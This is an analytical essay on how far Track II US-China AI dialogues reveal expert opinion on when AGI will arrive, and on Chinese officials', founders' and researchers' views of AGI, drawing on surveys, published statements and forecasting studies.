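People who attend Track II dialogues on AI have said a lot in public about fear, trust and chips, but almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. The ChinaTalk reader's remark about skeptics and believers is a rare exception, though it may be about China's policy rather than the technology. Even an accurate count of the skeptics at a dialogue would be little evidence of what experts in general think without knowing roughly how the participants came to attend.

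### What participants report hearing

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR in September 2026 that she had heard "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI" at several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, had noticed that Chinese participants now acknowledged being behind in some areas but thought AI was too important not to discuss. Neither account shows how many participants expect advanced AI soon. Someone can feel vulnerable because of today's hacking tools or because they expect a superhuman system in 2029.

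Other participants have described the balance of concern differently. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, wrote in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. But a participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". The Chinese mostly raised chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about catastrophes and loss of control. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also cited differing perceptions of risk, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These accounts may all be accurate, since people can be equally worried about AI for different reasons.

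A few reports come closer to AGI. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) describes a dialogue in Tokyo at which an AI expert from a leading Chinese university said there was some interest in AGI in China but that the idea wasn't driving Communist Party policy. This is useful testimony from someone who was probably well informed, but it comes from one person and is about policy. A government may ignore AGI because it thinks AGI is far off, or because it has more urgent uses for AI in its factories. Kulacki works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which co-hosted the meeting, and was arguing for cooperation with China, so he had a reason to pick out this part of the conversation.

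Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He doesn't say when they expect to reach it. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Tsinghua team, wrote an essay on AGI for the collection by Xiao and colleagues that lists AGI's "unpredictable timing" among the uncertainties and gives no date.

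### Twenty people around a table

Suppose a participant counted 12 apparent skeptics among 20 people. Even if the organizers had drawn those 20 at random from all AI experts, the true share of skeptics could easily be very different from 60%. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so believers could be the majority in the profession. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would take a random sample of about 370 people.

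Organizers don't invite people at random, which is a bigger problem. Imagine a profession of 1,000 people, of whom 300 believe advanced AI is coming soon and 700 are skeptical. The organizers of a dialogue invite 15% of the believers and 5% of the skeptics, perhaps because the believers have written more about the subject. Believers then receive 45 of the 80 invitations, or 56%, although they are only 30% of the profession. Inviting more people in the same proportions would not make the group more representative.

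The bias can also underrepresent believers. If the organizers invite 15% of the skeptics and 5% of the believers in the same profession, the dialogue has 105 skeptics and 15 believers, so believers make up only one in eight participants.

A dialogue can have mostly skeptical participants even if its organizers weren't looking for skeptics. The organizers of a dialogue on military AI want people who understand nuclear command or the Chinese army, and those people may have different expectations from AI researchers. Suppose 60% of AI researchers expect advanced AI soon, but only 20% of foreign policy specialists do. If a dialogue had five researchers and 15 specialists who were typical of their fields, three people from each group would expect advanced AI soon. The other 14 participants would be skeptics, even though most AI researchers in this example are not.

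For most dialogues between the United States and China, the example with the specialists is more realistic. The Tsinghua team had few AI researchers, and about 40 officials, scholars and business figures attended the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). A participant in such a meeting might hear more skeptics than believers even if AI researchers were evenly divided. The International Dialogues on AI Safety attract people worried about advanced AI, so the bias there probably favors believers.

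Diplomats aren't necessarily more skeptical than researchers. LEAP's early surveys found only small differences between computer scientists and policy experts, but its policy experts work on AI for a living, and a retired ambassador may not. As far as the published record shows, nobody has asked Track II participants for their timelines, so even the direction of the bias is partly a guess.

### The same people, heard again

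Attending more meetings doesn't necessarily teach someone more about wider opinion. Brookings (2025) describes the two sides of its dialogue with Tsinghua as "consistent teams", so someone who has attended all 14 rounds has mostly heard the same people. They may understand those people's views very well, but the repeated meetings add very little to what they know about anyone else's.

Public reports also feature some of the same people. Xiao Qian and Lu Chuanying spoke at the public event Brookings held in January 2025 and wrote essays for the 2026 collection. They also appeared together on a podcast, described in CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). These two experts account for much of the material, so a reader who found all three sources might overestimate how many Chinese experts had been heard from.

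Visits to laboratories have the same problem. *Mandate of AI* describes a nine-day trip to China in spring 2026 with a group of AI writers and researchers. Many of the Chinese researchers its author met were focused "with almost monastic intensity" on the technology, and didn't seem to feel responsible for the fate of humanity the way their counterparts in Silicon Valley often do. Interconnected (2026) and Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also describe nine days in China that spring with AI writers from the United States and Britain. All three accounts very probably come from the same trip, so any agreement among them is closer to one observation than to three.

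People can also come away from the same event with different impressions. Graylin and his colleague Paul Triolo both attended the Shanghai conference in July. Graylin concluded that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" about safety since the previous year. The difference makes sense because Graylin writes mostly about commercial labs and regulators, and Triolo mostly about the institutes that test models and study their risks. A reader who saw only one account would get a different idea of Chinese opinion depending on which it was.

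### What people say in the room

Participants also have reasons not to say exactly what they think. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes participants in one round as influential experts "with close government ties". Such a person may explain the government's position well without sharing it. If Beijing presents AI mainly as a tool for industry, a Chinese participant who expects advanced AI soon but sticks to the official line will sound like a skeptic.

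Three American researchers who traveled to China in April 2026 wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they weren't government representatives but "made the American case" on loss of control over AI. Their hosts could learn from them what that case was, but not how many American experts agree with it.

Participants who stay silent about unpublished capabilities would distort the count further. Suppose a room has 12 skeptics and eight believers, and half of the believers keep quiet to protect their companies' secrets. A listener would hear from 12 skeptics and four believers, so a ratio of three to two would sound like three to one.

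Translation can make someone's opinion hard to classify. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators used "safety" to mean security and control of information. If a Chinese participant says through an interpreter that the safety problems of advanced AI are manageable, they may mean that companies can stop chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects. An American participant could conclude that the speaker doesn't expect AI to become very powerful.

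Even when everyone is honest, the most vocal participants have too much influence on what people remember. If three confident speakers take up half of a session, a participant may mistake their views for the whole group's. Junior members of a delegation may also not want to contradict a former ambassador.

### A poll in a conference hall

Other informal measures have some of the same weaknesses, but they produce numbers. In late 2024, an AI researcher claimed to friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. To test this, the researcher stopped people at random at the conference and asked what the letters stood for. *My hobby* reports that only 63% of the 38 people who answered knew. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

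A poll's margin of error depends mostly on the number of people sampled, not on the fraction of the crowd they represent, so a sample of 38 can be useful even though NeurIPS (2025) put attendance that year at 19,756. For 24 correct answers out of 38, the Wilson interval is about 47% to 77%. That makes it quite likely that at least a fifth of the attendees didn't know the term, if the people who stopped to answer were typical. They may not have been, because the pollster had a companion and noticed that people's enthusiasm varied a good deal depending on who the companion was. The pollster repeated the exercise with 115 people in 2025.

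A researcher who doesn't know what "AGI" stands for may still have a view on when machines will be able to do most jobs, but the poll does suggest that people who argue about AGI are an unusual part of the field. A dialogue about AGI will draw its technical experts from those people, and few of the others would have much to say if they were invited.

### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Beforehand, the organizers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the talk. Their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5%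 among AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

The gap is large, but differences in who attended may not explain all of it. Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of giving a number. They also answered more than two years later. In 2025, the NeurIPS pollster asked 21 people at ICLR, another AI conference, for their chance of doom and got a median of 10%.

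Another question allows a cleaner comparison because both polls used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, and only four of the 89 people at the talk were undergraduates. Even so, the audience was probably a very poor guide to opinion at Harvard.

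### Whether discussion changes minds

The same audience answered again after a short talk by the book's co-author Nate Soares, a longer conversation in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The whole event took about an hour. The median answer rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

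The people who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% gave a higher probability afterward, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to conclude much about experts. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different speaker.

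The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer experiment in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute called the unworried group skeptics, but they were skeptical about danger, not necessarily about AGI's arrival.

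At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the unworried group's was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

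One remaining disagreement between the two groups was how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant area. They also started from different assumptions: the unworried participants thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried ones thought that a more intelligent species tends to be very bad for other species. The groups looked for events before 2030 that might bring their views closer together, but one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

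Many in the unworried group thought their own tiny estimates were worryingly high, and some regarded even a 1% risk as far too much. They would have sounded alarmed at a Track II dialogue, so tone would have been a poor way to sort these 22 people.

Both studies were about the danger of AI, not when advanced AI will arrive, so they can't show how a dialogue affects anyone's timeline. They suggest that experienced participants won't come to agree just because they keep meeting. A retired general who is new to AI may be easier to persuade. If so, the number of newcomers at a dialogue who expect advanced AI soon could depend on who gave the opening presentation.

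### What surveys miss

Dialogues are much better at revealing reasons and objections than at measuring how common they are, because one credible person can show that an objection exists, while estimating how many people share it takes a large sample. According to Geopolitechs, for example, some Chinese experts fear that joint safety tests would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Any inspection that required access to a model's inner workings would therefore probably be unacceptable. But without such access, inspectors might struggle to verify that either side was keeping its promises. A survey that asked whether the two countries should cooperate on safety could find a large majority in favor without revealing this problem.

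According to the same account, some Chinese observers distrust the United States because they think it proposes limits on a technology when its lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. Someone who believes this may hear an American warning that AGI is close as a negotiating tactic, and might argue against it whatever they privately expect.

Surveys can collect reasons too, and LEAP asks its experts to write theirs down. A dialogue also allows follow-up questions and lets people raise subjects nobody thought to ask about. Several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety tests modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. A dialogue can also help identify which proposals might succeed, which is more useful to a negotiator than the median date for AGI. Graylin concluded that proposals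 about loss of control were unlikely to get far in China, while joint efforts to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI had a better chance.

Governments can also use dialogues to try out ideas. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings to float ways of resuming the talks, then took the results into official channels. Sarah Beran, who worked on China at the National Security Council at the time, described this to NPR.

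Regular participants are also well placed to notice changes in tone. R. David Edelman, one of the Americans in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast from Geneva that people in Washington have complained for years that technology moves faster than government. He thought it was significant to hear the same complaint from Beijing. Hosts' habit of inviting the same people helps here, because someone who has listened to the same colleagues for seven years can tell when they start saying something new. The change may still be in the official line rather than in anyone's private opinion. When Edelman spoke, the two presidents had recently agreed to resume official talks on AI.

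### An anonymous questionnaire

Organizers could learn much more about participants' views on timelines by giving everyone a short anonymous questionnaire. The Harvard event showed that this is practical. Attendees scanned a code with their phones and answered four questions before the talk and five after it, and 129 of about 180 completed the first survey.

Organizers should copy their questions word for word from an existing survey, including its definition of AGI, so that they can compare participants' answers with those of a wider group. The form of a question affects the answer, so organizers could ask half of the participants for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it arrives by certain years. Separate translators should check that the Chinese and English versions mean the same thing.

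Anonymity would be harder to protect than at a public lecture. In a room of 20, "Chinese, technical, works at a company" may describe only one person. Organizers could ask only for a broad profession and combine results from several rounds before publishing. Some participants might still give their government's answer because they didn't trust the system, and paper ballots might reassure them more than an app.

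Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only the opinions of the people who attended. If organizers published how many people of each profession they had invited and how many had accepted, researchers could correct for some of the imbalance, as LEAP did, but not for organizers favoring believers or skeptics within a profession, because nobody would know the views of those left out.

It would also help to ask participants to guess the median answer of everyone else in the room. If their guesses were close, outsiders would have a reason to trust participants' accounts of the balance of opinion at other dialogues. If the guesses were usually off by ten years, a participant's remark that most people at a dialogue were skeptics would deserve much less weight, even as a description of that dialogue.

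## Whether Chinese experts and officials expect AGI soon

Public evidence fits the impression some people take from dialogues that China's leaders haven't built their AI policy around AGI. It fits less well with the idea that Chinese experts as a whole are skeptics. The founders of several leading Chinese AI companies say they are working toward AGI, and senior scientists argue about how to get there. But hardly any of them give a date, and the only survey that seems to have asked Chinese AI researchers for one was done in 2021.

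### The debate of 2025

The attendee who had met more skeptics than believers at Track II dialogues explained this by pointing to the arguments in ChinaTalk's staged debate. The debate's two characters mostly accept the same facts but disagree about what those facts show.

The Believer's evidence includes a spring 2023 statement in which the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, called for developing 通用人工智能, a term often translated as AGI. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programs. Company founders were blunter. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Liang had met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks of DeepSeek's rise to fame in early 2025.

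The Skeptic replies that the local programs were mostly about healthcare, city management and self-driving cars. When the industry ministry made AGI a focus of one funding round, it envisioned data centers with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The same round also covered the metaverse. At Xi's meeting, hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. And in 2023 Baidu waited months for a license to release its chatbot to the public, which suggests that regulators felt little urgency.

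The Skeptic and the Believer also disagree about chips. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but they were scattered among small data centers, many of them underused. The Skeptic takes this to mean that nobody with money believed in AGI strongly enough to gather the chips in one place. The Believer blames American export controls.

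ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy, where it found "no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short AGI timelines". It warned that the debate reflected early 2025, and that a change of tone or a sudden concentration of resources could change this assessment. It also criticized its own question for treating China as a single actor, since founders, officials and investors may have different beliefs.

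### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI built for one job such as recognizing faces. A chatbot that translates letters and writes code is already general-purpose AI. An official who wants to develop 通用人工智能 could therefore mean a machine as intelligent as a person or just better chatbots.

The Skeptic thinks the Politburo meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI. A couple of months after the 2023 meeting, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily referred to the meeting and explained the difference between specialized and general-purpose AI. Party media often clarify policy this way. The Believer answers that ChatGPT had just made AGI a worldwide topic, so the leaders must at least have discussed it.

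Researchers disagree about earlier documents too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces China's intention to build AGI to a 2017 national plan. It examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, found much work on technologies that could lead to AGI, and concluded that the intention was genuine. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers in 2017 could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI. The scientific papers are good evidence of what scientists were working on, but they can't show what the officials who wrote the plan meant.

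The term 通用人工智能 is less ambiguous in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which commits the government to exploring pathways toward 通用人工智能 and, separately, to promoting 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). Qian concludes that 通用人工智能 now means AGI, because otherwise the plan would list nearly the same thing twice.

That seems right, but "explore" is a mild word, and AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. This was also the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular, as DigiChina's *Forum* points out, so some mention of AGI was likely even if no official had come to believe in it.

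The English abbreviation "AGI" isn't always clearer. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles".

### What officials emphasize

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The government's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to spread AI through industries and public services. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* is the transcript of a January 2026 panel with Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. Gong said that the policy document, issued in August 2025, doesn't mention AGI. Its targets are for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

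These targets have no obvious connection to AGI. Someone who expected the technology to change completely within two years might not plan this way, although a government that expected AGI in 2028 could still want factories to adopt AI in 2027.

AI has become more important to China's leaders since ChinaTalk's debate, which described it as one priority among many. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that it was now "far and away the technology they care the most about". He didn't think this meant they believed AGI was close. He said people in the United States treat every new result as evidence about whether AGI is close, whereas China's political leaders haven't started from the conclusion that it is.

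Scientists who do think about AGI have some access to those leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. Zheng thinks that to reach AGI, a machine must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust when they change, as well as process data. Qian treats the briefing as the most direct example of such scientists' influence, though attending it doesn't commit anyone to Zheng's views.

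In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi devoted one of four parts to safety. He wanted countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). An American safety researcher could have said the same, and Graylin and colleagues report that one leading researcher at the conference joked about having written Xi's remarks. But this doesn't show that Xi expects AGI soon, because his published remarks on safety include no forecast and a leader can want control over AI at any level of ability.

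### What founders say

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, hosted the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a shortened translation of the talks. The speakers included Zhipu founder Tang Jie; Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent. DeepSeek didn't attend.

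Although the meeting had AGI in its name, the translated discussion contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called that "already very optimistic". His answer is about which company will lead, so it would be wrong to quote it as a Chinese estimate of the chance of AGI.

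The speakers' technical views are more helpful. Tang was "very confident" that 2026 would bring a major new approach to building AI, perhaps in memory or continual learning. He hoped such advances might make machines slightly stronger than people, but he called AGI a very long-term investment. Yao thought AI was already helping to improve itself, since Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, but he expected the change to be gradual. Lin said that the people doing the work were embarrassed by their own bugs and saw progress as linear, though it seemed exponential from outside.

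None of them dismissed AGI, and Yang argued that giving up on it would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization. But they also raised some of the gaps skeptics point to, such as poor memory and an inability to keep learning, so two listeners at the meeting could have come away with quite different counts of believers and skeptics.

The audience seems to affect how much companies talk about AGI. At Davos in the same month, the moderator asked Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, about China's focus on adoption and the absence of AGI from its policy. Zhang talked about the size of the Chinese market and the public's openness to new technology. That was a natural answer on a panel about government policy, but someone who heard only Zhang would have had little idea how important Moonshot's founder considers AGI.

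Liang has been the most committed of the founders. In June, the South China Morning Post reported that he had put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, nearly half the total. A source told the newspaper that he had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors at an online meeting in May. In late July, apparent minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Bloomberg hadn't verified them, according to Fortune (2026), but people familiar with the matter said Liang had paused a second funding round, partly out of frustration over the reports.

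ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyzes the minutes. In them, Liang calls AGI the company's "main quest" and says the central problem is getting models to keep learning by themselves, which he admits his team doesn't yet know how to do. DeepSeek plans to put most of its resources into this research, and Liang had considered closing its consumer products. He doesn't sound rushed, though, and ChinaTalk's impression was that he sees a great deal of work ahead before anyone should panic.

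Founders have an obvious reason to describe grand goals to investors. Liang's investment of 20 billion yuan of his own money makes his commitment more credible, although it also helped him keep control of the company. The reports are fairly strong evidence that he wants to build AGI but weak evidence that he expects to do it within a few years, so he may not be a believer by the definition used here.

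Chinese laboratory leaders seem to be speaking about AGI more openly. Xiao wrote in September that Liang and Tang had both recently discussed it in public and had emphasized long-term development, safety testing and responsible deployment. But ChinaTalk found no mention of the dangers of AGI in the leaked minutes. Xiao was arguing for US-China cooperation on safety, so he had a reason to stress what the two countries' laboratories have in common.

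Some business leaders remain doubtful. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had said by early 2025 that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. According to Qian, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI for practical problems and leave the pursuit of AGI to the Americans.

### What researchers say

Many senior Chinese scientists think that AGI will need more than language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a January 2025 policy brief on this criticism. Qian finds that several prominent researchers now favor some version of the same plan, in which a model learns from images and sound as well as text, builds an internal picture of how the world behaves, acts through a robot, and learns from what happens.

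Zhang Bo, who did pioneering robotics research at Tsinghua in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual environments, and finally with the physical world.

If they are right, AGI will probably take longer. Software can run thousands of experiments overnight, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to make each attempt in real time. Qian describes the Chinese approach as "far slower to close" than the software loop that American companies imagine. This is Qian's inference, since the scientists quoted don't give dates.

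This preference may also have a practical reason. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals but can draw on a very strong manufacturing industry, so a theory in which robots matter more than computing power suits them. Qian thinks American advantages shape American views in the same way. Not all Chinese experts agree, however. Liang considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later, which is close to the common view in Silicon Valley.

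In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that most company people who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. Zhu has his own project to promote, a virtual child called Tong Tong that his institute presents as an AGI agent, so his skepticism is about other people's work on AGI.

Researchers can also do work that Americans would associate with AGI without mentioning AGI themselves. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training and that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Such projects show why counting mentions of AGI is a poor way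 to measure what laboratories are attempting. They aren't evidence that the laboratories privately expect AGI, because automating programming is useful whatever they think about it.

### Money and chips since 2025

The Skeptic's argument about funding is now the most outdated. In early 2025, no major Chinese AI startup was valued above $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. DeepSeek has since raised $7 billion in its first funding round. American companies are still valued far higher, with Anthropic having planned to go public at $1.4 trillion, but some investors in China will now put billions into a company that says its goal is AGI.

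Those investors may not believe in AGI. Liang told them DeepSeek could soon become profitable if its sales to businesses grew enough. Graylin thinks the company's value comes from its fame as a national champion and the expectation that the state, which now owns part of it, will support it. The investor Allen Zhu, who once called AGI's advocates "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

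A broader survey of Chinese investors found that nearly 80% thought AI could bring disruptive changes, up from about 60% a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Investors Think China Will Match Developed Nations in Tech Development*. This is weak evidence about whether they expect AGI, because less advanced technologies such as the internet have also brought disruptive changes.

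The evidence about chips has shifted toward the Believer's view. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips were about two generations behind the best international ones, and that Chinese laboratories still trained their leading models largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. At AGI-Next, Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power. If companies go to this much trouble to get chips, a lack of belief can't be the only reason they have no giant clusters.

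Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At the July conference it displayed a system that links up to 8,192 chips, eight times as many as the ministry's data centers were supposed to have but still far fewer than 100,000. The system's first users are likely to be state-backed clouds, telecom companies and other organizations that need domestic equipment.

A company could also believe that AGI is close and still decide not to race. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on American work. Yao said at AGI-Next that once someone has proved something can be done, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. For a company with few chips, letting a richer rival pay for the failed experiments may be sensible even if AGI is only three years away. Chorzempa thinks Chinese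 companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier.

### Surveys of Chinese opinion

A good survey would be more useful than speeches. The closest thing to one is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), which reports 1,032 responses collected in China between May and July 2021. The questions were about "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI development, and 63 had honors from leading Chinese AI and computing organizations.

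More than three-quarters of respondents in AI thought that strong AI was possible. Respondents as a whole most often chose 2050 as the date, followed by "after 2120". Respondents with honors also estimated how far autonomous AI could get by 2030, using a scale based on animals. About a fifth chose the level of a fruit fly or lower, and fewer than 5% chose the human level.

People often misread one of the survey's numbers. Zeng and Sun report that about 89% of respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120". This running total includes everyone who chose 2050 or any other date, so only about 11% didn't expect strong AI at some point. In a later *Survey* article on Chinese students, Corvino and Li (2024) gave the figure as the share who thought strong AI would appear only after 2120, which makes the respondents look far more skeptical than they were.

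Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than scholars elsewhere, but they based this partly on the same running total, which has no end date. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave earlier dates than others. Neither result is conclusive, because Asia is much larger than China and the Chinese survey was open to anyone who came across the link, which the researchers shared partly through their own WeChat contacts. The Chinese survey was also done more than a year before ChatGPT. No later survey of Chinese AI researchers' timelines appears to be public.

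Corvino and Li's own survey, from April 2024, covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than people, about a third disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely to agree than those at Peking University. The question set no deadline, so the answers don't show how soon students expected this to happen.

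Corvino and Li recruited the students from online forums at two elite universities, and they warn against applying the results to China as a whole. The responses were anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some cautious. This matters more for questions about government regulation than for this one. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since many of the students will have graduated and the AI they had in mind is more than two years old.

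### Disbelief or discretion

Chinese officials' silence about when AGI might come could mean that they don't expect it soon. Their adoption targets and the lack of any known national project to build AGI fit that explanation. But as Gong pointed out at Davos, the AI+ document doesn't mention chips either, and nobody should conclude that the government fails to understand the importance of chips or of AGI. China had already set up a $47 billion fund for its chip industry, so the government can leave a subject out of one document and still care about it a great deal.

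Officials might also keep quiet on purpose. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate suspects that they use modest language to avoid alarming Washington. If so, it doesn't always work. A regular participant in AI dialogues writes in Geopolitechs that American experts sometimes fill the gap by imagining a secret Chinese Manhattan Project.

Chinese officials aren't stopping all discussion of AGI in the press. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* cites a report by Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, that Liang puts AGI ahead of profit. In August, Yicai also published an opinion article called *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026). These articles don't show what officials themselves think, and officials may disagree with one another or be undecided.

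The government's actions may eventually be more informative than its statements. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders told Graylin the same month that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. He wasn't sure whether they hadn't yet heard about the plans, whether officials disagreed about the policy, or whether the planned limits were narrower than reported. Officials would have good reason to want such limits if they thought AGI was close, but also if they only wanted to keep a valuable export from competitors.

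## Whose forecasts have held up

Over the past two years, AI has improved faster on benchmarks and in mathematics than most experts and superforecasters expected. This counts in favor of people who expect advanced AI soon, although some of them have made confident predictions that failed. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for AGI itself.

The number of people on each side is very weak evidence of who is right. Experts read the same papers and share many assumptions, so a large majority can make the same mistake. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI solved such a problem in 2026.

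### What a fair score needs

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a date, a test that both sides would have accepted in advance, and a known outcome. A prediction that AI will soon change everything has no date or test, and the outcome of LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI isn't known yet. Anyone comparing skeptics with believers therefore has to use shorter-term forecasts and assume that people who are accurate about those will also be more accurate about AGI.

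Many forecasts are probabilities, which are harder to score than dates. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance gets 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One bad score means little, so the measure is useful only when averaged over many questions.

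Scoring forecasts before their deadline also creates a bias. If someone predicts that the best AI system will score 14% on a test by the end of the year, a higher score in January can prove the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until December 31. Someone who checks a set of such forecasts halfway through the year will tend to find more that were too low than too high, even if the forecasters had no bias.

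### Programming tests and time horizons

In LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

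However, the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that AI could solve. That is a smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests, though the experts' forecast was still much too low.

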